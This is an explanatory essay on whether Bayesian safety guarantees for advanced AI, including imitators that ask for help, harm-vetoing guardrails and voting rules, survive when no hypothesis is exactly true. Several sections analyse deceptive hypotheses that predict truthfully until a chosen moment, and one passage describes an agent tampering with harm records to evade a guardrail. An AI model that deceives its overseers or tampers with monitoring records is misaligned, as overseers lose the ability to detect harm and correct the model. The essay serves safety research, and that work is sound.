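# Whether non-realizability undermines Bayesian safety guarantees for advanced AI systems

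## Bayesian mixtures and the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each of many hypotheses and updates those probabilities as data come in. Several proposals for making advanced AI safe use such a learner. The system acts on its own only while the hypotheses it still considers plausible agree, or only while none of them predicts serious harm. Otherwise it stops or hands the decision to a person. The theorems behind these proposals assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly true, which learning theorists call realizability. This assumption may well fail for a system that has to predict people, companies or other AI systems, and researchers disagree about how much of the safety argument then still holds.

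### What the learner computes

A learner observes a sequence of symbols and, before each one, assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. The symbols might be weather readings, words, or the choices of a doctor whom the learner imitates. The designer gives the learner a hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$, a finite or countably infinite list of candidate models that each assign a probability to every possible sequence. Each hypothesis $\nu$ has a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, and the weights sum to 1. After each symbol, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave that symbol (the likelihood), then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior weights. The learner's prediction, called the Bayesian mixture, is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, using the current weights.

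Suppose there are two hypotheses about a clerk who approves or rejects requests. Hypothesis A gives approval a probability of 0.9, hypothesis B gives it 0.5, and their prior weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The mixture's initial probability of approval is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. If the clerk approves, A's weight rises to 0.18/0.58, or about 0.31, and the mixture's probability of approval rises to about 0.62. After ten approvals in a row, A's weight is about 0.99.

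Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, shows that this step-by-step updating is the same thing as one weighted sum over whole sequences:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the first $n$ symbols and $\xi$ is the mixture. He also argues for the weights $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis, so that simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

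The next step requires the list to be countable. In a continuous class, such as every possible bias of a coin, each hypothesis has prior probability zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains the usual fix, which is to use the prior weight of a small neighbourhood around the truth. This requires some smoothness and adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

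### The bound when the truth is in the class

If a learner gave probability $p$ to an event that then happens, its log loss is $-\ln p$ nats. The KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution, $\xi$ the mixture, and $D_n(\mu\|\xi)$ the divergence of the mixture from the true distribution, added up over $n$ predictions. By the chain rule of probability, this total equals the expected value of $\ln\big(\mu(x_{1:n})/\xi(x_{1:n})\big)$ when the data $x_{1:n}$ are drawn from $\mu$.

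Now assume that $\mu$ is in the class. The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of the terms is $w(\mu)\mu(x_{1:n})$. A sum of that kind is at least as large as any of its terms, so $\xi(x_{1:n}) \geq w(\mu)\,\mu(x_{1:n})$ for every sequence. Divide, take logarithms, and take the expectation:

$$D_n(\mu\|\xi) = \mathbf{E}\,\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} \leq \ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

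This completes the proof. The right-hand side does not depend on the number of steps, so the same constant applies to a thousand predictions or an endless run. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) credits the result to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1978, and states it directly for the infinite case.

The total expected error is finite over an infinite run, so large errors must become rare. If the truth has prior weight $2^{-100}$, the total is at most 69 nats. Hutter's inequalities then imply that the mixture's probability for any given symbol is off by more than 0.1 at fewer than 7,000 steps in expectation, however long the learner runs. The theorem does not specify when those steps will occur.

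Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the truth's prior weight $w(\mu)$, halving that weight adds only 0.69 nats, so a designer can spread belief over an enormous class without raising the bound much. Michael Cohen pointed out in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021) that if a learner predicts with its single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging, its error bound scales as $1/w(\mu)$, because every wrong hypothesis ranked above the truth could fail at a different step. With a weight of $2^{-100}$, that allows about $10^{30}$ mistakes. He thought it preposterous that real data would produce such an unlucky arrangement, at least early in a run.

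### Realizability, and being close to it

Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the class and has positive prior weight, however small. Game theorists call this a "grain of truth" when the thing being predicted is another learning agent. Non-realizability, or misspecification, means that no hypothesis in the class is exactly true.

The strength of the assumption depends on what the hypotheses describe. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) require only that the class contain the policy of the person their system imitates, meaning the rule by which she chooses her next action given everything so far. Other proposals require the class to contain a true model of the learner's surroundings. Hutter does not regard even that as a serious constraint if the class is large enough, since it can include every distribution that a computer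 program could generate. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object that a learner with such a class has to be much bigger than the world it predicts. A machine inside the world cannot hold an exact model of it, if only because the model would have to include the machine.

Approximate realizability means that some hypothesis in the class is close to the truth, where "close" must be defined each time. Hutter treats two favourable cases. In the first, the truth is a weighted average of finitely many hypotheses in the class, and the original bound holds with an adjusted weight. This covers a person who tosses a coin on her first morning to choose between two routines and then keeps to her choice, but generally not one who tosses again every morning. In the second, the class contains a hypothesis whose total divergence from the truth never exceeds some constant $c$. The bound then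 rises by $c$ and remains a constant. This second condition is demanding because the total over an endless run can stay finite only if the hypothesis's errors shrink towards zero.

In a more ordinary case, the best hypothesis remains slightly wrong at every step. The natural measure of this error is the gap per step, which is the average KL divergence per prediction between the truth and the best hypothesis in the class. Even when the gap is tiny, the error can matter. If an accident has a one-in-a-million chance per step, a hypothesis that gives it a one-in-a-billion chance has a gap of only about 0.000006 nats.

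### The bound when the truth is missing

The proof needs one change. The mixture is at least $w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n})$ for every hypothesis $\nu$ in the class, true or not. Insert $\nu$ into the ratio and split the logarithm:

$$D_n(\mu\|\xi) = \mathbf{E}\,\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\nu(x_{1:n})} + \mathbf{E}\,\ln\frac{\nu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})} \leq D_n(\mu\|\nu) + \ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

The first term is the total divergence of $\nu$ from the truth, which grows in proportion to the length of the run if the divergence per step is steady. The second term is the earlier constant, now calculated for $\nu$.

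Suppose the best hypothesis has weight $2^{-100}$ and a gap of 0.001 nats per step. This hypothesis is very good, about as wrong as giving 52.2 per cent to an outcome whose true probability is 50 per cent. Even so, the accumulated gap equals the constant after about 69,000 steps and is the larger of the two from then on.

| Steps | Bound in nats, truth in the class with weight $2^{-100}$ | Bound in nats, best hypothesis with weight $2^{-100}$ and a gap of 0.001 |
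|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 70 |
| 69,000 | 69 | 138 |
| 1,000,000 | 69 | 1,069 |
| 100,000,000 | 69 | 100,069 |

Hutter handles the nearby hypothesis by folding the extra divergence $c$ into the prior, treating the truth as if it were in the class with weight $w(\nu)e^{-c}$. The last column can also be read this way. With a gap of 0.001 nats per step, the effective weight halves every 693 steps. After 69,000 steps, the bound is the same as for a learner whose designer gave the truth a prior weight of about $2^{-200}$.

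The inequality holds for every $\nu$, so we can use whichever hypothesis gives the lowest bound, and that choice changes with time. A cruder hypothesis with weight $2^{-20}$ and a gap of 0.01 gives a better bound than the more accurate one for about the first 6,200 steps. A weight of $2^{-100}$ is also generous for anything resembling a model of the world. In the discussion under Cohen's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supposed models of a trillion bits. At that size the constant is around 700 billion nats, and a gap of 0.001 would take some 700 trillion steps to add up to the same amount. The drift therefore matters least when the constant is large, which is also when the original guarantee was already weak.

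For many purposes, such as weather forecasting, the growing bound is acceptable because the average loss per prediction still settles at no more than 0.001 nats above the ideal. The mixture's cumulative loss also never exceeds that of any hypothesis $\nu$ in the class by more than the constant $\ln 1/w(\nu)$. Demski and Garrabrant call this relative bounded loss, and it holds whether or not the world is in the class. But they also note that without realizability, probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of hidden quantities may be wrong, and the posterior may oscillate forever.

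A fair coin gives a simple example of this oscillation. Suppose the class contains only two hypotheses, one giving heads a probability of 3/4 and the other 1/4, with equal prior weights. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 3/4 hypothesis by three, and each tail divides them by three. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between the number of heads and tails so far, which grows arbitrarily large in both directions and keeps returning to zero. After 10,000 tosses a difference of 100 is unremarkable, and it puts the odds at $3^{100}$ to one in favour of a false hypothesis. Later the odds favour the other hypothesis, which is also false. A learner that treated a high posterior weight as a sign of truth would be nearly certain of a false hypothesis most of the time.

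The problem can be worse for uncountable classes, which are too large to list. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, describes such classes for which some predictor does as well on average as the best member, while every Bayesian mixture of the members permanently falls short by a fixed amount. He recommends choosing a class large enough to include the process that generates the data, even if prediction over so large a class is harder. This is sensible when possible, but it may not be possible for a learner smaller than its world.

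### Deceptive hypotheses

People care about the total rather than the average because a rich class contains programs, and a program can contain something that pursues a goal. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that many short programs simulate whole universes with agents in them, and that these agents would try to influence the predictions of anyone who gave those programs weight. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject this story as far too complicated to get much prior weight. Following their restatement of it, a deceptive hypothesis is one that predicts well until a chosen moment and then predicts falsely to bring about some outcome.

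A deceptive hypothesis that copies the truth exactly until a chosen moment earns the same likelihood as the truth at every earlier step, so data gathered before that moment can't change the ratio between their weights. The loss from false predictions limits how often such hypotheses can mislead the mixture. Suppose the truth has prior weight $2^{-100}$, a group of deceptive hypotheses with the same chosen moment has $2^{-90}$ in total, and the data have eliminated everything else. The group outweighs the truth by 1,024 to one, and at its moment the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of about 1 in 1,025. If that outcome was certain and the learner then observes it, the loss is 6.9 nats and the whole group is eliminated. The truth's prior weight bounds the total loss at about 69 nats, which allows about ten such events over the system's lifetime.

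This is why a bound on total error seemed to offer a way to limit deception. Cohen's post presented the imitation result as a limit on what a "mesa-optimizer", a part of a learned model that searches for ways to reach a goal, could accomplish. Even ten events may be too many. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that an agent that learns only by trying actions can't tell which untried action leads to disaster. The proposed guarantees therefore add a way to stop or ask for help before the false prediction leads to an action. They still depend on the constant, and with a gap of 0.001 nats per step, the bound allows another event of the same size every 6,900 steps for as long as the system runs.

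Researchers disagree about whether that extra room undermines the guarantees in practice. Some think that large learned models come close enough to the truth for the gap to be harmless. Others think that misspecification is the central difficulty, because an advanced system has to predict monitors, overseers and other AI systems that are reacting to it. Still others think that the guarantees are weakened mainly by how much prior weight deceptive hypotheses have compared with the truth, and by training methods that never compute a Bayesian posterior.

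## Three guarantees and where each one uses the true hypothesis

If the true hypothesis is missing, how much of a safety guarantee still holds depends on which steps of its proof use that hypothesis. Three proposals have arguments explicit enough to check line by line: an imitator that asks for help when its models of a person disagree, a guardrail that vetoes dangerous actions by a separate AI system, and a voting rule that limits how often deceptive hypotheses can force the learner to ask for help.

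### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues consider a system that imitates a trusted person, the demonstrator. At each step the system either chooses an action itself or makes a query, which lets the demonstrator choose. The environment never resets, whereas earlier theory of imitation learning relied on restarts. Without restarts, a single mistake can change everything that follows, so the system has to act much like the demonstrator from the beginning, not only in the long run.

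The hypotheses are policies that she might be following. Their weights change only at queries, because the imitator's own choices carry no information about what she would have done. To decide which hypotheses to take seriously, the imitator ranks them by posterior weight. A hypothesis belongs to the plausible set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it:

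$$\Pi^{\alpha}_h = \Big\{\pi_n : w(\pi_n \mid h) \geq \alpha \sum_{m \leq n} w(\pi_m \mid h)\Big\}$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $\pi_n$ is the hypothesis with the $n$th largest posterior weight. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The second hypothesis passes because 0.3 is a third of 0.6 + 0.3. The third and fourth fail because 0.06 is about 6 per cent of 0.96 and 0.04 is 4 per cent of 1. A smaller $\alpha$ lets more hypotheses in, but never more than $1/\alpha$ of them.

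For each action $a$, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and uses that as its own probability of choosing $a$. These minima usually add up to less than 1. The imitator queries with the probability $\theta$ that is left over:

$$p(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^{\alpha}_h} \pi(a \mid h), \qquad \theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a p(a \mid h)$$

In the clerk example, the clerk approves a request with probability 0.9 under hypothesis A and 0.5 under hypothesis B. While both are plausible, the imitator approves with probability 0.5, rejects with probability 0.1, and asks the clerk with the remaining 0.4. Suppose the prior weights are still 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and every query ends in an approval. B then leaves the plausible set after the seventh approval if $\alpha$ is 0.1, and after the fifteenth if $\alpha$ is 0.001. Once only A is left, its probabilities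 add up to 1, so the imitator stops asking.

This can go wrong even when the truth is in the class. If B is the clerk's real policy, the first seven answers will all be approvals in one run out of 128. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the imitator would then act on A forever, because without queries it never gets the data that could bring B back. To avoid this, a designer has to set $\alpha$ well below the prior weight of the truth. Cohen and colleagues recommend a few orders of magnitude, but admit they have no general method for estimating that weight.

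The idea of acting on the worst case among plausible models comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). Its agent pursues reward rather than merely imitating. The agent keeps the most probable models of its whole environment, enough to cover a share $\beta$ of the posterior (say 95 per cent), and follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn clearly more reward, or when every plan has a worst case of zero.

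Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before and that a program within a chosen limit on time and memory can detect. The agent itself causes the first occurrence of $E$ with probability at most $(1-\beta)/(c\,w(\mu))$, where $\mu$ is the true model of the environment. The proof uses another model in the class, a copy of the true model that predicts zero reward forever once $E$ happens. Until then, the copy's weight stays at $c$ times the true model's, just as a deceptive hypothesis keeps a fixed ratio to the truth before its chosen moment. Unlike a deceptive hypothesis, the copy makes the agent more careful. While the agent considers the copy, any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero reward from then on. The copy is built from the true model, so the proof works only if the true model is in the class.

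### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested their imitator in a small simulation. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation settles four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian dishes. For each client and each question, she says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The hypothesis class contains all $3^{12}$ = 531,441 possible policies. A client quits when the recommendations so far are more than 100 times likelier under some other set of preferences than under his own. He also quits immediately if a recommendation lacks a feature he always wants.

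With $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$, the imitator queried the employee about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 random seeds, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation at three steps in eight on average, so the employee handled only about 4 per cent of the requests.

The imitator was nevertheless very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the policy with nearly all the posterior weight assigned a probability of 0.22 to one recommendation for the second client. Another policy, with about one four-millionth of the weight, assigned it 0.11, and the imitator used 0.11.

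### Why the truth stays plausible

The safety of the imitator depends on the demonstrator's true policy, $\pi^d$, remaining in the plausible set. Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues bounds the probability that it does:

$$P\big(\pi^d \in \Pi^{\alpha}_h \text{ at every step}\big) \geq 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)}$$

In the travel agency, if all policies start with equal weight, the chance of failure is at most $10^{-14}$ × 531,441, or about five in a billion. For the clerk who follows B, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, the chance is at most 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, which does not rule out the unlucky run of approvals.

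The proof follows the inverse of the truth's posterior weight, $W = 1/w(\text{truth} \mid \text{data})$. Let $\mu(x)$ be the true probability of the next answer $x$, and $\xi(x)$ the probability that the Bayesian mixture gives it. Bayes' rule multiplies the truth's weight by $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$, so it multiplies $W$ by $\xi(x)/\mu(x)$. Now average over the answers that can occur, counting each by its true probability:

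$$\mathbf{E}[W_{\text{next}}] = \sum_x \mu(x)\, W\, \frac{\xi(x)}{\mu(x)} = W \sum_x \xi(x) \leq W$$

The true probabilities cancel, and the mixture's probabilities add up to at most 1, so $W$ never rises on average. In other words, $W$ is a supermartingale. In the clerk example, if A is true and has weight 0.2, $W$ is 5. An approval lowers it to about 3.22 and a rejection raises it to 21. Approval has probability 0.9 under A, so the average is 0.9 × 3.22 + 0.1 × 21, which is still 5.

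A supermartingale doesn't rise on average, but it can still rise in an unlucky run. Ville's inequality (1939) limits how likely this is. If a supermartingale is never negative and starts at $W_0$, the probability that it ever reaches a level $L$ is at most $W_0/L$. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a share whose price is $W$. Nobody can expect to profit from holding such a share. If its price had more than a one-in-ten chance of reaching ten times the starting value, an investor could buy at the start, sell at that level, and make money on average even if the share became worthless in every other case.

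For the imitator, $W_0$ is $1/w(\pi^d)$. The true policy can leave the plausible set only if its posterior weight falls below $\alpha$, because the combined weight in the definition is at most 1. So the level $L$ is $1/\alpha$, and Ville's inequality gives a failure probability of at most $\alpha/w(\pi^d)$.

This argument uses the true hypothesis twice. First, the true hypothesis must have positive prior weight, because otherwise $W$ starts at infinity. Second, the probabilities cancel only if the hypothesis whose weight $W$ tracks assigns exactly the probabilities that generate the answers. If that hypothesis is only close to the truth, they do not cancel, and $W$ can rise on average.

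The inequality cannot be improved much in general. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a true hypothesis and one rival. The probability that the first symbol is a 1 is 0.05 under the true hypothesis and 1 under the rival. Under both, every later symbol is a fair coin toss. In 5 per cent of runs, the first symbol is a 1. If the true hypothesis had a small prior weight, its weight then falls to about a twentieth of that value, and no later data can restore it.

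### How many queries, and how likely a bad event

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly faithful and useless. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues limits the asking. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions and $\theta_t$ the query probability at step $t$,

$$\mathbf{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3 \leq |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)} + 12\right)$$

The sum is finite even over an endless run, so queries must become rare, although they need not stop altogether.

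The proof begins much like the proof of the mixture's error bound. Rank the hypotheses by their weight after the data $x$, and let $\rho_n(x)$ be the sum of $w(\nu)\nu(x)$ over the top $n$. Even the first term of this sum is at least as large as the truth's own term, so

$$\rho_n(x) \geq w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$$

This line needs positive weight on the truth. The weighted average of the top $n$ hypotheses then converges to the truth, with a total squared error of at most $6/w(\mu) + 3$. The averages of the top $n$ and the top $n-1$ differ only by the $n$th hypothesis. If both are close to the truth, and the $n$th hypothesis makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the top-$n$ average, then that hypothesis must also be close to the truth. Dividing by the share multiplies the bound by $1/\alpha^2$, because the errors are squared, and adding up over as many as $1/\alpha$ plausible hypotheses multiplies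 it by another $1/\alpha$. The left side has a cube because the imitator learns only at queries, which occur with probability $\theta$, and the squared disagreement at such a step is of the order of $\theta^2$.

The bound contains $1/w$, whereas the bound for the full mixture contains only $\ln(1/w)$. The membership of the top $n$ changes as data arrive, and allowing for those changes in the proof makes the bound larger. If the truth has prior weight $2^{-100}$, $\alpha$ is a thousandth of that and there are two actions, the bound is about $10^{131}$, against 69 nats for the mixture. Even in the travel agency, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{50}$ for a run of 32,768 steps, so the theorem doesn't explain why 487 queries were enough there.

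Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better bound is possible. They suggest letting the demonstrator make every choice for a while, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half the weight confidently predicts one action and half another, a single step nearly doubles the weight of the truth. The method barely helps if the wrong hypotheses almost always agree with the truth and each departs from it at a different step. Christiano expected competent deceptive hypotheses to behave this way.

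The safety result, Theorem 5, compares the imitator with the demonstrator. It applies when neither the demonstrator nor the environment reacts to whether a person or a machine chose an action, a condition Cohen and colleagues call fairness. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on learning theory, commented under michaelcohen's post that identical actions by a person and a machine are different physical events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference.

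Let $B$ be a bad event that can happen within $t$ steps, and $P_d(B)$ its probability if the demonstrator makes every choice. Let $P_i(D)$ be the probability, with the imitator running, that $B$ happens and the true policy stays plausible throughout. Writing $s$ for the right-hand side of the query bound, the theorem is

$$P_i(D) \leq \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_d(B)} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{(t^2 s)^{1/3}}{3\,P_d(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

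An event that is unlikely enough under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. But the bound on the imitator's probability shrinks slowly as $P_d(B)$ goes to zero, only as fast as the inverse cube of $\log 1/P_d(B)$.

The proof relies on the fact that, while the true policy is in the plausible set, the minimum over the set can't exceed the true probability $\pi^d(a)$. The imitator therefore chooses $a$ on its own with probability at most $\pi^d(a)$. Queries add $\theta\,\pi^d(a)$, so the total is at most $(1+\theta)\,\pi^d(a)$. For example, if the clerk follows A, he would reject a request with probability 0.1 on his own, and the combined system rejects it with probability 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14. The product of the factors $1+\theta$ over all $t$ steps limits how much more likely any history can become, and the query bound limits this product. The result depends only weakly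 on $P_d(B)$ because a very unlikely event might be one in which the querying lasts far longer than usual.

The claim about the minimum is the step that requires the true policy to be in the set. If it is not, every plausible hypothesis may give a dangerous action more probability than the demonstrator would.

The theorem gives almost no useful bound for events with ordinary small probabilities. With the travel agency's numbers, it can guarantee that the imitator's risk is below 1 per cent only for events whose probability under the demonstrator starts with more than $10^{20}$ zeros after the decimal point. It is far more useful for actions the demonstrator would never take. If $\pi^d$ gives an action probability zero and is in the plausible set, the minimum over that set is also zero, and the imitator never takes that action. In the simulation, this covers the fatal mistake of leaving out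 a feature that a client always wants.

### Checking actions against the most cautious plausible hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues use a plausible set for a different purpose, to check each action that another AI system proposes. Their system vetoes the action if an upper bound on the probability of harm exceeds a chosen threshold. They compare the hypotheses to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if she is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than hers.

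Each hypothesis predicts the observations and assigns a probability of harm to any proposed action. It has to describe both the environment and the policy that generated the data, so realizability is a stronger assumption here than for the imitator.

The simpler version of the result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Let $\tau^*$ be the true hypothesis, $w(\tau)$ the posterior weight of a hypothesis, and $h(\tau)$ the probability of harm that it gives. The guardrail picks the hypothesis $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product $w(\tau)h(\tau)$, which favours hypotheses that are both plausible and alarming. With probability 1 there is some number $N$ of observations after which $h(\tau^*) \leq h(\tilde\tau)$ always holds. The proof needs two inequalities:

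$$w(\tau^*)\,h(\tilde\tau) \geq w(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \geq w(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*)$$

The left inequality holds once the true hypothesis has the largest posterior weight, and the right one holds because $\tilde\tau$ maximises the product. Dividing by $w(\tau^*)$ gives the bound.

A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 shows that the posterior converges to the true hypothesis, except perhaps when the truth belongs to a set of hypotheses with total prior weight zero. The proof needs $w(\tau^*) > 0$ at this step because, in a countable class, a hypothesis with positive weight can't belong to such a set.

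Doob's theorem does not give a value for $N$, and before that point the bound can fail badly. Suppose the truth has a posterior weight of 0.05 and gives harm a probability of 0.5, while a rival has weight 0.9 and gives it 0.04. The products of weight and harm probability are 0.025 and 0.036, so the guardrail selects the rival and puts the risk at 4 per cent when it is 50. The more closely a rival resembles the truth, the longer it keeps its weight, because the log odds between them move towards the truth, on average, by their KL divergence per observation. At 0.001 nats, it takes about 6,900 observations to reduce the rival's odds by a factor of 1,000.

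For an acting system the observations aren't independent, because what it sees depends on what it has already done. The truth may then never come out on top. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the plausible set, with the same definition as for the imitator, and the same argument from Ville's inequality. Let $\eta$ be the probability of failure that the designer will accept. If $\alpha < \eta\,w_0(\tau^*)$, where $w_0$ is the prior weight, the truth stays in the plausible set for ever with probability at least $1-\eta$. In that case, at every step and for every proposed action,

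$$h(\tau^*) \leq \max_{\tau \text{ plausible}} h(\tau)$$

The last step of the proof uses the fact that the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value for any member, so it holds only if the true hypothesis is in the set.

This version has no waiting period, but it requires more caution. If the truth has a prior weight of 0.001 and the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005. Up to 20,000 hypotheses can then be plausible at once, and one that predicts disaster is enough for a veto. Bengio and colleagues also derive a bound without a plausible set, by dividing the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability by $\eta\,w_0(\tau^*)$. With the same numbers, a hypothesis that has 1 per cent of the weight and gives harm a 1 per cent chance is enough to raise this bound to 2, which is too high to limit a probability.

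An experiment with a simulated gambling machine illustrates the trade-off between safety and reward. In each episode, an agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten levers, each with ten known yes-or-no features. The expected payoff depended on which features counted, which gave 1,024 hypotheses. If a payoff exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with $\alpha$ near zero blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the mixture's estimate of harm. Each hypothesis started with a weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives a guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.001, which is at the cautious end of the range.

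The guarantee also depends on what the data record. One hypothesis might describe whether harm occurs, and another whether the records show harm. Both make the same predictions while the records are accurate, so no data can separate them. If the agent tampers with the records, the hypothesis about real harm loses weight to the one about records. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough $\alpha$, both are very likely to be in the plausible set until the tampering begins. The guardrail could therefore veto the first act of tampering, provided that the hypothesis about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

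### Counting the queries that deceptive hypotheses can force

The imitator's query bound does not distinguish deceptive hypotheses from merely mistaken ones. In the discussion under michaelcohen's post, Kosoy replied to Christiano's worry that the number of queries would grow like $1/w(\text{truth})$ by sketching an argument that does distinguish them.

Kosoy simplified the problem to two possible predictions, 0 and 1. Every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty, and a predictor outputs the prediction whose hypotheses have more total weight. The designer knows that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least $\delta$ and that the deceptive hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$, and starts by deleting every hypothesis with a prior weight below $\delta$. Kosoy also assumed that any predictor without deceptive hypotheses is safe, even if it sometimes errs,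 and that asking the person never makes safe behaviour unsafe. She wanted a formal justification for the first assumption and said the second was open to question.

At each step, consider the hypotheses that no answer has yet contradicted. Let $p_0$ be the total prior weight of those that predict 0, and $p_1$ the total for those that predict 1, without rescaling. The algorithm has three rules:

- If $p_0 > p_1 + \varepsilon$, or if $p_1 = 0$, output 0.
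- If $p_1 > p_0 + \varepsilon$, or if $p_0 = 0$, output 1.
- Otherwise query, and delete every hypothesis that the answer contradicts.

A short run with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 and $\delta$ = 0.05 might go as follows.

| Step | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | Action | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | Query, answer 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | Output 0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.28 | Query, answer 0 | 0.20 |
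| 4 | 0.13 | 0.07 | Query, answer 1 | 0.07 |

The remaining 0.07 is too little for two hypotheses of weight 0.05 or more, so only the true hypothesis is left and the algorithm never needs to make another query.

The outputs are safe because deceptive hypotheses hold at most $\varepsilon$ of the weight. If 0 leads by more than $\varepsilon$, it would also win a vote among the other hypotheses, and such a vote is safe by assumption. Deceptive hypotheses can therefore cause a query but can't determine the output. In the remaining case, $p_0$ or $p_1$ is zero, so all the hypotheses agree. The true hypothesis is among them, so the output is correct.

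The number of queries is at most on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta$. The algorithm queries only when $p_0$ and $p_1$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the answer removes one side. If the total weight before the query was $M$, at most $(M+\varepsilon)/2$ is left. While $M$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$, each query roughly halves it, so after $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries the remaining weight is at most $2\varepsilon$. Each later query still deletes at least one hypothesis, since both sides had some weight. Every hypothesis weighs at least $\delta$, so at most $2\varepsilon/\delta$ of them remain to be deleted.

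If the deceptive hypotheses have a combined weight of $2^{-90}$ and the truth has a weight of $2^{-100}$, this allows at most 90 + 2,048 = 2,138 queries. The truth's tiny weight hardly matters by itself, because almost all of those queries come from the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$, which is 1,024 here.

The counting argument doesn't use the true hypothesis, because any answer removes one side whether or not a hypothesis on the other side is true. The proof does need the true hypothesis when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Without a true hypothesis of weight at least $\delta$, the answers could eliminate all the honest hypotheses and leave only deceptive ones, which might then agree on a harmful output.

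Kosoy expected removing the simplifications to be mostly a technical matter. Christiano accepted her count for people whose choices are deterministic. For people who choose partly at random, deceptive hypotheses could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one bold false prediction. He expected that case to take something like $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$ queries, or about a million in the example above. Cohen was less sure the extension would be easy, because a sequence of probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, which is impossible when every term is 0 or 1.

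## The view that large learned models are close enough to realizable

All three proofs assume the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, and their bounds get worse as that weight shrinks. Some researchers think a large enough learner will meet this condition, or miss it by too little to matter. They rely partly on Cohen's arguments about what a learner could contain and partly on evidence about what large neural networks learn.

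### A model larger than the person

A machine inside the world can't hold an exact model of that world. According to michaelcohen, this is no obstacle for an imitator, because its hypotheses are policies that one person might be following, and the machine can be bigger than that person. It also doesn't have to model itself, since it isn't the person it imitates.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of a suitable class, which contains every program that computes a policy in linear time, meaning time at most proportional to the length of the history. Each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight. The time limit keeps the imitator computable, and it is a reasonable assumption for a person, since a brain does a limited amount of work per second. If a program of a billion bits reproduces a person's choices exactly, the true model has a prior weight of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.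 This weight is tiny but positive, so the mixture's total error stays below 700 million nats however long it runs.

Exact realizability is difficult because each hypothesis predicts the next action from the recorded history alone. A real clerk also acts on things outside the record, such as a bad night's sleep or a rumour about an applicant. The imitator can only treat these influences as random, and the correct probabilities for her next action depend on how likely each influence was. An exact model of the clerk therefore has to include some of her surroundings, which may be much larger than the imitator. An approximate model can leave most of them out, so the argument is much stronger for approximate realizability than for exact realizability.

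### The world outside the computer

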